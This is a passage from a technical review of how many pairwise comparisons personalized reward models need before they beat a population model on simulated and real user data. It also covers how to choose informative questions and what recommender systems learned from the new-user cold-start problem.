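| 8 own | 73.6% | 65.8% |
| 16 own | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 32 own | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 own and 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 own and 16 from similar users | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 8 from similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |
| Population model, for comparison | 67.2% | 63.3% |

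Adding similar users to the user's own comparisons helps a little, but 32 scores from the user's own comparisons do almost as well. The difference could be chance, since the standard errors are about 1.6 points on Arena and 0.7 on PRISM. The benefit disappears when going from 8 to 16 similar users, which brings in people who are less similar to the user.

The table also allows a test that the FSPO study lacked. With eight scores in both cases, replacing the user's own comparisons with those of similar people lowered accuracy by 7 points on Arena and 8 on PRISM, so the predictions depend on whose comparisons the model receives. Some of the difference may come from earlier turns of the same conversation, which contain information about the topic as well as the person.

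### When the prior is wrong

All these methods use assumptions from training to infer preferences that the comparisons don't reveal. If those assumptions come from simulated users, they may not fit real users.

Suppose 10% of people like long answers and the rest like short ones. If a model is trained on users who follow their tastes 97% of the time, one choice of a long answer raises its estimated odds that the user likes long answers from 1:9 to about 3.6:1, and it starts predicting long answers. But if real people follow their tastes only 80% of the time, 69% of those who make that choice like short answers. The model would be wrong about most of the people for whom it changed its prediction, and a population model would have done better.

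Singh and colleagues wanted their simulated users to overlap enough for a model to transfer what it learned from one to another, so they regenerated data when users disagreed too much. This may leave the model poorly prepared for someone who disagrees with nearly everyone. The random additions to the personas help to avoid stereotypes, as Singh and colleagues point out, but tastes added at random are unrelated to each other, so a model can't learn from them how one real taste predicts another.

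The best reply to these objections is that a very small support set is useless without a strong prior. Suppose half of users like short answers and half like long ones, and that 80% of the first group also like plain wording while 80% of the second prefer elaborate wording. If people follow their tastes 80% of the time, one choice of a short answer makes it 68% likely that the user likes plain wording, although the comparison had nothing to do with wording. A model without this prior would need further comparisons to learn anything about wording. The prior helps only if it is right. If the relationship were reversed among real users, the same inference would be wrong 68% of the time.

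A strong general model can apparently predict much of what a person wants from the question alone, so a useful prior doesn't have to be about individuals. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of responses to questions that real people had posted online. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response in each pair to meet the asker's particular requirements and the other to avoid them. Without any information about the asker, the same model identified the response meant to meet the requirements in 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject. GPO, VPL and SynthesizeMe, all based on a much smaller model, scored 58% to 68%.

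The benchmark is an imperfect test of this. Gemini 3 Flash may have an advantage on responses it wrote itself, and human raters found the rejected responses somewhat less helpful in general, not just less suited to the asker. The benchmark also has only one question per person, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt the personalized methods, which normally rely on several comparisons from each user.

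## Measured accuracy as comparisons accumulate

With the right assumptions, a model can guess a person's tastes from one or two choices. Researchers test how many comparisons it needs to beat the population model by varying the number each new user supplies and measuring accuracy on that user's other choices. With simulated users, ten comparisons are often enough, and the gain in accuracy can exceed 10 percentage points. With real people, the gains range from almost nothing to about 5 points, depending partly on how well the researchers trained the population model.

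### Simulated users

Barreto and colleagues measured accuracy at eight support set sizes for simulated users, who consistently follow their likes and dislikes on 13 traits. The responses came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 61,000 response pairs. The researchers trained the shared reward functions on 60 users. A population model correctly predicted 62.6% of the new users' choices.

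| Comparisons from each new user | Personalized model | Gain over population model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% | −7.8 |
| 3 | 57.5% | −5.1 |
| 5 | 58.9% | −3.7 |
| 10 | 70.5% | +7.9 |
| 30 | 76.6% | +14.0 |
| 50 | 77.7% | +15.1 |
| 70 | 78.4% | +15.8 |
| 90 | 79.0% | +16.4 |

The break-even number is between five and ten comparisons. Ten comparisons give about half of the gain from 90, and 30 give about 85% of it. The figure for 30 is the least certain, with a 99% confidence interval of ±8 points.

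Accuracy with one comparison is close to guessing, which suggests that each user's weights start from scratch rather than from a typical user's. A developer could avoid this low early accuracy by using the population model until about the tenth comparison, or by pulling each new user's weights towards the average.

The jump of nearly 12 points between five and ten comparisons is odd, because learning curves usually flatten as they rise. Barreto and colleagues added the results for one, three and five comparisons in an extension of the original experiment, so a difference between the two sets of runs may explain part of the jump. The amount of information available doesn't explain it, because even ten comparisons provide at most ten bits, and a full description of one user takes about 11.5 bits when each trait has a 70% chance of being liked.

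For the same simulated users, the number of comparisons needed to match the population model depended heavily on the method. A more complex network reached only 55% accuracy with ten comparisons and 57% with 100, so it would need more than 100 to match the population model. Barreto and colleagues also put ten comparisons into the prompts of Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two language models from 2024, and both predicted little better than chance.

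The examples also didn't help Gemini predict the preferences of a simulated user who cared only about helpfulness, as rated by GPT-4. It was 63.4% accurate without any comparisons and 62.0% accurate with ten. The models may have been bad at judging less familiar traits, such as the share of adverbs, but that wouldn't explain this result. Today's language models are much stronger, so the result may not apply to them.

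Dong and colleagues tested larger support sets with new PersonalLLM users:

| Method | 30 comparisons | 100 comparisons | 300 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Population model, trained further on the new user's comparisons | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| Reward model of the most similar seen user | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Group preference optimization (GPO) | 83% | 85% | 85% |

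Separate models trained on each user's full data, about 100,000 comparisons, also reached 85%, but GPO matched them with a thousandth of the data. GPO had already gained 9 of the 11 points with 30 comparisons, the fewest Dong and colleagues tried, so its break-even number could be much lower. Further training made the population model slightly worse, even with 300 comparisons.

These averages may depend on which simulated users count as new. In Dong and colleagues' tests, GPO's accuracy ranged from 46% to 84% across the eight seen PersonalLLM users.

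Xu and colleagues also used PersonalLLM, but gave the model only nine comparisons from each new user. For the most varied users, LoRe was 91.2% accurate and the population model 81.8%. For users who were more alike, LoRe was 94.0% accurate and the population model 89.0%. LoRe's advantage was smaller for these users, at 5 points rather than 9, as we would expect when people agree more often.

On HelpSteer2, extra comparisons from new users made much less difference. When Xu and colleagues increased the support set from 10 to 50 comparisons, the accuracy of their method, PerSPL, rose from 65.5% to 66.0%. These figures appear to average seen and new users, because in the main results PerSPL scored 65.0% for new users and 65.5% overall with ten comparisons. Only the new users supplied extra comparisons, so accuracy for them probably rose by about one point. Meta reward modeling, the method of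 Cai and colleagues, stayed at 64.7%.

A likely reason is that most errors on HelpSteer2 have little to do with the individual user. Even a model that had the user's exact weights on the five human ratings would have to predict those ratings from the text. More comparisons from one new user hardly help with that prediction, but more training data can. When Xu and colleagues increased the number of comparisons per training user from 50 to 200, PerSPL's accuracy improved.

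### Real people

Cai and colleagues tested the same set of methods on PRISM and Reddit TLDR. On PRISM, each new user supplied half of their data, probably about ten comparisons. The population model was 64.2% accurate for new users. Most of the earlier personalized methods did no better, and PAL was the least accurate at 61.4%. Meta reward modeling reached 65.2%.

Part of that one-point gain comes from the newer reward model that the 65.2% version used to convert responses into numbers. The population model apparently used an older one. With the older reward model, meta reward modeling was 64.9% accurate, so personalization added at most 0.7 points.

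The same correction applies to Reddit TLDR, where each new worker supplied 50 comparisons. The population model was 67.8% accurate. Meta reward modeling reached 69.6% with the newer inputs and 69.0% with the older ones, so the correction reduces its gain over the population model from 1.8 to 1.2 points.

Even these small gains are uncertain. If the two models disagree on 15% of comparisons and each of the 1,287 PRISM participants has ten test comparisons, the standard error of the average gain is about 0.3 points, so the 0.7-point gain is only about two standard errors above zero. On Reddit TLDR, the main limit on precision is the number of workers. If the true gain varies across workers with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average gain over all 40 workers has a standard error of 0.8 points. Cai and colleagues repeated each experiment with 20 random divisions into seen and new users,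 but the repeats drew on the same people.

Cai and colleagues also varied the size of the support set, and accuracy rose steadily with size for every personalized method they tested. GPO and VPL did relatively well at every size, while LoRe improved noticeably only with larger support sets. This suggests that the person's own comparisons help, but a method that starts near the population model's accuracy and ends 1 or 2 points above it has a nearly flat learning curve.

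Meta reward modeling was 69.6% accurate for seen workers with 100 comparisons each and 69.7% accurate with 150. Its accuracy was almost the same for new workers with 50 comparisons each. The groups contain different people, but random assignment makes them similar on average, so these results also show little sign of improvement between 50 and 150 comparisons.

Dong and colleagues went much further with the five most active Reddit TLDR workers, training both a shared personalized model and a separate model for each worker:

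| Training comparisons | Population model | Shared personalized model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 66% | 61% |
| 35,000 | 64% | 68% | 62% |

The shared personalized model caught up with the population model somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 training comparisons. The separate models were slightly ahead of the population model at 10,000 and behind again at 35,000. However, an existing reward model that Dong and colleagues had not trained on data from these workers was already 65% accurate. The shared personalized model was only one percentage point more accurate than that model at 10,000 comparisons and three points more accurate at 35,000.

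The Chatbot Arena test by Xu and colleagues is closer to ordinary chatbot use, though it includes only 38 very active visitors. In each run, 19 of them were new users who supplied 12 comparisons each. The population model was 78.1% accurate for new users, LoRe 78.4%, meta reward modeling 77.2% and PerSPL 81.0%. LoRe's 0.3-point lead over the population model is far too small to count as a gain, since the 19 users have only about 285 test comparisons in total.

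PerSPL's lead of 2.9 points is more promising. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment five times and report that PerSPL beat LoRe by 2.7 points, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 4.3. But the interval reflects only variation between runs, which all used the same 38 people. Across seen and new users, PerSPL was 82.0% accurate and the population model 79.2%, a difference of about 16 of the 571 test comparisons. If the two models disagreed on a tenth of the comparisons, that difference would be about two standard errors. PerSPL also learned from the responses in 3,166 other comparisons, with the choices and users' identities removed, so its lead doesn't come only from the 12 comparisons.

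### A steep rise from one to three comparisons

Zhang and colleagues report a much steeper learning curve for real people. On the filtered Chatbot Arena data that Ryan and colleagues prepared, their model P-GenRM was 59.8% accurate with one comparison, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. This would mean accuracy levels off after three comparisons.

Much of the apparent gain disappears when we compare these figures with a suitable baseline. P-GenRM builds on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that was 56.4% accurate without personal information. P-GenRM with three comparisons is 16 points more accurate. But adding past choices to Llama's prompt without further training raised its accuracy only to 58.5%, so most of the 16 points required training, which also teaches a model what people in general prefer.

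A population model trained from the same language model was 67.2% accurate. With one or two comparisons, P-GenRM was less accurate than the population model, but with three it was 5.5 points more accurate. OpenAI's o3, a stronger language model, was 64.5% accurate without any personal information, about the same as P-GenRM with two comparisons.

The 5.5-point gain seems to depend on the person's own choices, because accuracy fell to about the population model's level when Zhang and colleagues used only the preferences of similar people.

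The shape of the curve is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report a standard error of 1.9 points for the result with three comparisons, based on five runs. If the other results are about as precise, the difference between any two results has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The rise from one to two comparisons is then less than two standard errors, and the rise from two to three comparisons is about three standard errors. The drop at four comparisons is too small to distinguish from noise.

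These standard errors also leave out the uncertainty from having few people, since the filtered Arena data comes from only 131 visitors.

It is also strange that the third comparison helps more than the second and the fourth doesn't help at all. P-GenRM normally receives three comparisons, so it may handle one or two badly because its training rarely included so few. The curve would then partly reflect that training, and a model trained on shorter histories might do better with one comparison.

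On filtered PRISM data, P-GenRM with three comparisons was 65.3% accurate, and the population model was 63.3% accurate. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the 2-point gain is measured about as precisely as the 5.5-point gain on Arena.

### How the baseline changes the gain

Xu and colleagues followed the Reddit TLDR setup of Cai and colleagues, with 20 seen workers who supplied 100 comparisons each and 20 new workers who supplied 50. Both papers include a general reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, which neither team trained any further. These are the accuracies for new workers:

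| Model | Cai and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General reward model, no further training | 64.5% | 64.6% |
| Population model | 67.8% | 64.3% |
| GPO | 68.0% | 64.6% |
| VPL | 67.7% | 56.9% |
| PAL | 65.9% | 56.4% |
| LoRe | 68.6% | 68.4% |
| Meta reward modeling | 69.6% | 69.8% |

The general reward model is almost equally accurate in both papers, so the test comparisons must be about equally difficult. LoRe and meta reward modeling also each have nearly the same accuracy in both papers. But the population model is 3.5 points less accurate in the second paper, so meta reward modeling's gain over it rises from 1.8 points in the first paper to 5.5 in the second.

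The lower figure probably reflects a poorly fitted population model. The model's accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3.8 points, compared with 0.8 in the experiments by Cai and colleagues. It was also no more accurate than the general reward model, which calculates its scores from the same 4,096 numbers. A well-fitted population model should match those scores and improve on them by learning what these workers prefer. VPL and PAL were disadvantaged for a different reason, which is that Xu and colleagues ran them with the much smaller language models from the two methods' original code.

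The problem is more serious on HelpSteer2. For the more varied simulated users, PerSPL was 65.0% accurate, the general reward model 62.6%, and the population model 53.0%. PerSPL therefore improved on the general reward model by 2.4 points and on the population model by 12. The 2.4-point gain is more informative, because a developer could use the general reward model without collecting any comparisons.

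Training choices also affect the accuracy of personalized models. PerSPL calculates its scores the same way as LoRe. When Xu and colleagues trained PerSPL only on comparisons, without its additional techniques, it was 69.5% accurate for Reddit TLDR workers seen in training and 69.7% for new ones, compared with 65.3% and 68.4% for LoRe. Differences in training settings alone can change accuracy by 1 to 4 points, as much as most of the measured gains from personalization for real people.

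A stronger language model can also reduce the gain from personalization by improving the baseline. Zhang and colleagues repeated their Arena experiment with Llama 3.1 70B, which is about nine times as large as the model they first used. The population model improved from 67.2% to 71.1%, but P-GenRM improved only from 72.7% to 73.4%, so the gain fell from 5.5 points to 2.3. Some of this drop could be due to chance. On PRISM, the gain rose slightly with the larger model, from 2.0 points to 2.8.

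The same problem affects results from simulated users. For the most varied PersonalLLM users, Xu and colleagues report 82% for the population model, while *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* reports about 90%. LoRe's 91% is 9 points above the first figure but only about 1 point above the second. The two papers may have drawn their simulated users differently, which could explain part of the gap between their figures.

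### Break-even numbers the evidence supports

The table lists the main results for new users, except in the row for seen workers. For meta reward modeling, it uses the version with the same inputs as the population model. These are apparently the older inputs in Cai and colleagues' experiments and the newer ones in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

| Dataset | Real or simulated | Comparisons per person | Population model | Personalized model | Source |
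|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, 13 tastes | Simulated | 5 | 62.6% | 58.9% | Barreto and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback, 13 tastes | Simulated | 10 | 62.6% | 70.5% | Barreto and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback, 13 tastes | Simulated | 90 | 62.6% | 79.0% | Barreto and colleagues |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated | 30 | 74% | 83% (GPO) | Dong and colleagues |
| PersonalLLM, most varied users | Simulated | 9 | 81.8% | 91.2% (LoRe) | Xu and colleagues |
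| HelpSteer2, more varied users | Simulated | 10 | 53.0% (general reward model: 62.6%) | 65.0% (PerSPL) | Xu and colleagues |
| PRISM | Real | About 10 | 64.2% | 64.9% (meta reward modeling) | Cai and colleagues |
| PRISM, filtered | Real | 3 | 63.3% | 65.3% (P-GenRM) | Zhang and colleagues |
| Reddit TLDR | Real | 50 | 67.8% | 69.0% (meta reward modeling) | Cai and colleagues |
| Reddit TLDR | Real | 50 | 64.3% | 69.8% (meta reward modeling) | Xu and colleagues |
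| Reddit TLDR, five seen workers | Real | 35,000 in training | 64% | 68% (shared model) | Dong and colleagues |
| Chatbot Arena, active users | Real | 12 | 78.1% | 78.4% (LoRe), 81.0% (PerSPL) | Xu and colleagues |
| Chatbot Arena, filtered | Real | 3 | 67.2% | 72.7% (P-GenRM) | Zhang and colleagues |

Accuracies from different rows aren't directly comparable, even when the dataset has the same name. The two Arena population models differ by 11 points mainly because Ryan and colleagues removed comparisons that were unlikely to divide opinion, which left harder ones.

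For simulated users, there is good evidence that the break-even number is about five to ten when the model can build on what it learned from many earlier users. Barreto and colleagues measured a break-even number in that range, and LoRe was already well ahead after nine comparisons on PersonalLLM. GPO's result shows only that its break-even number is below 30.

For real people, most of the experiments give only upper limits on the break-even number. The best methods were ahead of the population model on average after about ten comparisons on PRISM and 50 on Reddit TLDR, but they may have broken even earlier. P-GenRM's accuracy passes the population model's between two and three comparisons. This is the lowest break-even number in the table, but it comes from one method and data from 131 people. PerSPL was probably ahead after 12 comparisons on Arena, whereas LoRe and meta reward modeling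 were not clearly better than the population model.

A low break-even number can also be misleading. A model that starts with the population model's predictions and adjusts them gradually could break even after one comparison, but with a gain too small to notice. On Reddit TLDR, a person who makes 50 comparisons can expect a gain of 1 or 2 points over a well-trained population model, and another 100 comparisons add almost nothing with current methods.

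These gains are also averages over people, so 50 comparisons may raise accuracy by much more than 2 points for someone who often disagrees with the majority, and may not raise it at all for someone with ordinary tastes.

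## Choosing which comparisons to ask

In most of the experiments above, each new user's comparisons were ones they had already made or ones the researchers had drawn at random. Choosing the questions may reduce the number needed, but estimates of the reduction vary widely. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* reports that, with simulated users, 15 chosen comparisons did as well as more than 40 random ones. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that five chosen questions did only as well as six random ones.

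### Why some questions are worth more

Suppose a person's ideal answer length is somewhere between 0 and 1,000 words, and each comparison shows whether it is above or below some boundary. If every question halves the remaining range, four answers narrow it to a sixteenth, or about 60 words. If the boundaries fall at random, narrowing it that far takes 30 answers on average, because most boundaries land in parts of the range that earlier answers already ruled out.

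The saving looks smaller when measured by accuracy. A model that guesses the middle of the remaining range predicts 75% of this person's choices correctly before any questions, about 92% after four random ones and 98% after four chosen ones. Four random questions therefore provide most of the possible gain, and choosing questions mainly reduces the number needed to gain the last few percentage points.

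Choosing which pairs to ask about helps more when many pairs are uninformative. In the earlier example of two types of user who differ on a quarter of pairs, asking only about those pairs would reduce the average number of questions from 19 to 5. But the developer needs a model of how people differ to know which pairs those are.

### Expected information gain

The expected information gain of a question is how much its answer should reduce the model's uncertainty about the person, averaged over the possible answers. We can calculate it as

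gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | person)

where H is uncertainty in bits. The first term is the model's uncertainty about what this person will choose. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the model knew exactly who the person was, averaged over everyone the person might be.

Suppose the new user resembles one of four earlier users, each equally likely at first. The table shows how often each earlier user would choose response A, and how much information each pair provides:

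| Pair | Users 1, 2, 3 and 4 choose A | Gain at the start | Gain after the new user chooses A on pair 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80%, 80%, 20%, 20% | 0.28 bits | 0.18 bits |
| 2 | 80%, 20%, 80%, 20% | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 3 | 80%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.21 bits | 0.27 bits |
| 4 | 80%, 80%, 80%, 80% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 5 | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Pair 4 is useless because the four users agree on it, and pair 5 because each of them is equally likely to choose either option. Pairs 1 and 2 tie as the best questions, so the model might begin with pair 1. After the answer, it multiplies each earlier user's probability by the chance that this user would have given the same answer, then rescales the products to add up to 100%. If the new user chooses A, the probabilities change from 25% each to 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%. Pair 2 is now the best question because it separates users 1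 and 2. If the new user chooses A again, the probabilities become 64%, 16%, 16% and 4%.

The same calculation can determine when to stop asking. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) studied robots that use comparisons to learn what their users want. Their method subtracts a penalty from each question's expected information gain and stops when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. They prove that this is the best time to stop, because a series of further questions can't be worth more on average than the sum of what each is worth on its own. The developer still has to decide how many bits a minute of the user's time is worth.

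### Eight questions about app screens

In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) used expected information gain to learn which app screens a person likes. Twenty people judged the same 600 pairs of screens, which language models had generated. The researchers then treated each person in turn as a new user and the other 19 as earlier users. To predict the new user's choice on an unfamiliar pair, the model finds the 100 most similar pairs that the earlier users judged. It then combines the earlier users' answers on those pairs, giving more weight to people who seem similar to the new user.

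| Method | Chosen questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' method | 0 | 61.12% |
| Peng and colleagues' method | 8 | 62.05% |
| Personal weights on visual features | 8 | 59.80% |
| Screen-rating model, trained further on the answers | 8 | 59.03% |
| GPT-5.2 with the answers and a summary of the person's tastes | 8 | 57.98% |
| GPT-5.2 with the answers | 8 | 56.78% |
| Screen-rating model without personal data | 0 | 56.46% |

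The method beat the best baseline by 2.24 points, with a 95% interval from 0.54 to 3.79. Most of that lead comes from the pooled judgments of the earlier users, and the eight answers raised the method's accuracy by only 0.93 points. That gain is uncertain, because each person had only 120 test comparisons. If the eight answers changed a tenth of the predictions, the standard error would be about 0.65 points. The baselines received the same chosen questions, so the experiment compares ways of using the answers and doesn't show whether choosing the questions helped.

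Improving the population model could have raised accuracy more than asking the eight questions did. Participants' choices matched the majority about 70% of the time, so a perfect population model could have been several points more accurate than this one.

Peng and colleagues also tested the method on 12 new people, who each answered eight chosen questions and described their tastes in writing. For each of 20 requests, GPT-5.2 generated 16 screens from the written description. The preference model picked one screen, and a language model given the description picked another. Participants compared these two with an unselected screen generated from the description and a screen generated without personal information. The preference model's picks won 60% of their comparisons, the language model's picks 51%, the unselected screens 48%, and the screens generated without personal information 41%.

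This looks much better than a gain of 0.93 points, but the study didn't include picks the same preference model made before it was given the eight answers. That version already predicted choices better than any baseline, so its picks might have won nearly as often.

### Asking where a person's weights are least certain

PReF doesn't compare the new user with a list of earlier ones. It estimates the person's weights on the shared reward functions, then asks about the pair for which errors in those weights would matter most. If d lists the differences between two responses' scores on the shared functions, PReF looks for the pair with the largest value of

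√(dᵀ H⁻¹ d), where H = βI + Σ p_s (1 − p_s) d_s d_sᵀ

The sum runs over the comparisons the person has answered, p_s is the predicted probability of choosing the first response in comparison s, and β is the strength of the pull towards zero. H grows in the directions that past questions covered, so questions similar to those get a lower value.

For example, suppose the two functions are thoroughness and informality, and β is 1. The person has answered four questions about pairs that differed by two points in thoroughness and not at all in informality, and the model had predicted a 50% chance of either answer each time. Another such pair has a value of 0.89, while a pair that differs by two points only in informality has a value of 2, so PReF picks the informality pair next. It can also generate two new responses that differ strongly in the least certain direction.

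Unlike expected information gain, this rule doesn't account for how predictable the answer is. A pair with very large differences can get a high value even if the model already predicts the person's choice with 95% probability.

According to the paper, 10 to 20 questions are enough to determine a person's weights. The comparison with random questions used simulated users, but the researchers also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, mostly graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering. Each volunteer answered 15 chosen questions and then, for 15 more prompts, compared an ordinary GPT-4o response with one revised to suit their estimated tastes. Volunteers preferred the revised response 67% of the time, with a 95% interval from 57% to 77%.

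Some volunteers preferred the revised version almost every time, and others were close to indifferent. The researchers suggest that their reward functions, learned from simulated users with seven kinds of taste, may have missed what some people cared about. The study had no group that was asked random questions and no responses revised for somebody else's tastes, so it can't show how much of the 67% came from choosing the questions or from personalizing the responses.

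### Finding one good response

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* introduced UserAlign in November 2025. UserAlign solves the easier problem of finding a response the person likes in a fixed pool of responses to a single prompt.

UserAlign begins with all plausible weights on the responses' features. At each step, it takes the response that currently looks best and finds its strongest challenger, the response that could beat it by the widest margin under any weights still plausible. The person chooses between the two, and UserAlign discards all weights inconsistent with the choice. It stops when no challenger could win by more than a set margin.

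Discarding weights after a single answer treats every answer as error-free, which makes the search much faster. With simulated users and questions about food, UserAlign stopped after about 19 questions, and the response it chose beat the default 99% of the time. A version that allowed for mistakes had not finished when it reached the limit of 199 questions, and its chosen response won 85% of the time.

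The researchers then recruited 960 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants looked for a food suggestion among 20 or a picture among 40. Some answered UserAlign's questions and others answered random ones, with about 120 sessions in each setting. At the end, they compared the selected response with the model's default response. Half of the participants followed their own tastes, and the other half played a character from a short description. The table shows how often the selected response won:

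| Task and tastes | Questions | Random pick | Random questions | UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, own tastes | 5 | 43.8% | 73.3% | 79.2% |
| Food, own tastes | 10 | 43.8% | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Images, own tastes | 10 | 42.3% | 78.3% | 79.8% |
| Images, own tastes | 20 | 42.3% | 79.2% | 82.4% |
| Food, character's tastes | 5 | 44.2% | 71.7% | 82.5% |
| Food, character's tastes | 10 | 44.2% | 78.3% | 89.2% |
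| Images, character's tastes | 10 | 46.9% | 75.6% | 81.7% |
| Images, character's tastes | 20 | 46.9% | 81.5% | 90.0% |

Asking any questions at all made the biggest difference. For people with their own tastes, five random questions about food raised the win rate by almost 30 points, and choosing the questions added another 6. At the larger number of questions, UserAlign's lead averaged 8 points across the four groups, more than three standard errors. It averaged 6 points (1.7 standard errors) for the two groups who followed their own tastes, so the evidence is weaker for the people who matter most for personalization.

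Familiarity may also have helped UserAlign, which keeps showing the current favorite. Some participants had therefore chosen the same response several times before the final comparison, and they may have picked it again to be consistent.

Finding one good response takes fewer questions than learning to predict all of a person's choices. If nothing is known about how the responses relate to each other, a knockout tournament finds the best of 16 in 15 comparisons, while a complete ranking takes at least 45. The tournament doesn't need to compare responses that have already lost, but a general model has to predict those choices too. A high win rate is also easier to achieve than high accuracy, because the selected response only has to beat the default and needn't be the best in the pool.

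Choosing the comparisons is especially valuable in this kind of search. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) analyzes how to find the best k of n items. With random comparisons, every item must be compared as often as it takes to separate the kth-best item from the next one. A method that chooses its comparisons can concentrate on the items near that cutoff. In one example, the number of comparisons it needs grows roughly with n², compared with n³ for random comparisons.

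Another test used simulated users and a pool of 1,000 food suggestions, too many for a person to read. After ten questions, the selected response won 91% of the time with UserAlign and 76% with random questions.

However, UserAlign starts again with every prompt. At ten questions per prompt, someone with 20 prompts would answer 200 questions, whereas they would answer the eight questions about app screens only once. UserAlign makes sense for a single important choice, such as a logo design, but few people would answer ten questions before every chatbot reply.

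### The same questions for everyone

A developer can also give every user the same questionnaire. In *FaST*, Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025) propose one with fewer than 100 questions, each with several responses from which the user picks a favorite. They argue that tailored questions are impractical when the developer doesn't yet know anything about the user. With a fixed set, the developer doesn't have to generate new responses for each person, and users' answers can stay on their own devices.

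FaST gives the whole questionnaire to GPT-4o, which proposes 20 features, such as humor, that distinguish the responses. A small language model scores every response on each feature, and the user's answers determine a personal weight for each feature. Picking one of four responses can provide two bits of information, twice as much as a comparison of two, although the user has more to read.

Thonet and colleagues tested this on two sets of simulated users, with GPT-4o making all the choices. For ten fantasy characters who each chose among three actions in 64 situations, FaST picked the right action in 69% of new situations, compared with 33% for guessing. For eight users who each chose among four explanations for 50 questions, it picked the right explanation 75% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On the second task, accuracy was nearly as high with only 16 questions. But these eight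 users differed in only three either-or tastes, so three bits were enough to tell them apart, and real people would probably need more questions.

The study didn't compare the fixed questionnaire with tailored questions. The closest evidence comes from Bose, Li and colleagues, whose system, CAPE, asks simulated users directly about up to 15 qualities, such as whether they want humor or formal definitions. It uses correlations learned from earlier users to infer preferences it hasn't asked about. Five chosen questions closed 24% of the gap between responses based on average preferences and responses based on full knowledge of the user, compared with 21% for five random questions. Without the learned correlations, asking more questions hardly helped.

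Choosing probably saved so little because any question about a quality provides some information, and the model can't predict which two to four qualities a user cares about. Random pairs of responses vary more in how informative they are, since many hardly differ in anything the user cares about. A developer can remove such pairs from a fixed questionnaire once, for all users, and may get much of the benefit without tailoring the questions to each user. Recommender systems have used both fixed and tailored sign-up interviews for years.

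A fixed questionnaire also helps with later users, because everyone judges the same responses and the developer can compare people directly. The separate prompts in PRISM don't allow this.

### Hard questions and wrong models

The pairs a model is least certain about can also be the hardest for the person to judge. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast it should move, between 0 and 10 meters per second. To halve the range, it could ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 meters per second, but nobody can see the difference. Under an older selection rule, designed to eliminate as many possibilities as possible, a choice between two identical options is among the best possible questions.

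Expected information gain avoids this problem by subtracting the person's uncertainty about the answer. A choice between 4.9 and 5.1 gains almost nothing because the answer is nearly random. A choice between 2 and 8 has the same midpoint, so it also halves the range, but most people can answer it easily. In tests with 15 people in computer simulations and 12 with a real robot, participants found these questions easier than those from the older rule. With simulated users, expected information gain also led to slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions.

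This solution works only if the model can identify which questions are hard. Peng and colleagues report that some participants changed their minds on repeated or similar pairs when opinion was divided. A search for differences between people tends to select these divided pairs. Their method treats a quick, confident answer and a hesitant one alike. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), which personalizes vibration feedback, people instead rate their confidence in each choice. The system gets this rating only after asking, so it assumes a typical level of noise when it selects the next pair. Bıyık and colleagues found that offering an "about equal" option also reduces wrong answers.

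UserAlign is more sensitive to wrong answers, because a single one can rule out the person's true weights. If 10% of answers are wrong, only 35% of people will answer ten questions without a mistake. The results with people were still good, probably because the search can end at a response the person likes even if the weights are wrong.

A wrong model can also lead to the wrong questions. If it has no feature for humor, for example, the selection method never picks two responses that differ only in humor. Random questions would include some such pairs, and the model's repeated errors on them could alert the developer to the missing feature. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on an accurate model of how people choose. Mixing in a few random questions helps guard against a wrong model, though it saves slightly fewer comparisons.

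Accuracy measured on the chosen questions is also misleading. A model that is right about 70% of ordinary pairs may be right about only half of the chosen ones, because it selected them for being hard to predict. If the selection rule favors pairs with unusually large differences, accuracy can instead be higher on the chosen pairs than on ordinary ones. The answers are still suitable for fitting the person's weights if the model's assumptions hold, because the choice of each question depends only on earlier answers, which the fit already includes.

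The developer needs separate random pairs to measure accuracy. The PReF study reserved the last 15 of each volunteer's 30 comparisons for evaluation and used random prompts for them. Peng and colleagues tested on screens that had not appeared in their questions. Testing this way offsets much of the saving from selecting questions. If the developer only needs to measure the average gain, one or two random questions from each of many users are enough.

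## What recommender systems learned about new users

Since the 1990s, developers of film recommendation sites have tried to predict newcomers' tastes from a few answers, a task they call the cold start problem. They have far more data from real people than chatbot researchers do. One dataset from MovieLens, a film site run by the GroupLens research group at the University of Minnesota, contains a million ratings from 6,040 people, or about 166 each. Market researchers have studied the related question of how many product choices a survey should ask each person to make.

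### Predicting a rating from two short vectors

The most successful form of collaborative filtering is matrix factorization, which also dominated the Netflix Prize, a competition for predicting film ratings that ended in 2009. It predicts user u's rating of film i as

μ + b_u + b_i + p_u · q_i

Here μ is the average of all ratings, b_u is how far this user's ratings tend to lie above or below that average, and b_i is the same offset for the film. The vectors p_u and q_i are short lists of numbers that describe the user's tastes and the film's qualities.

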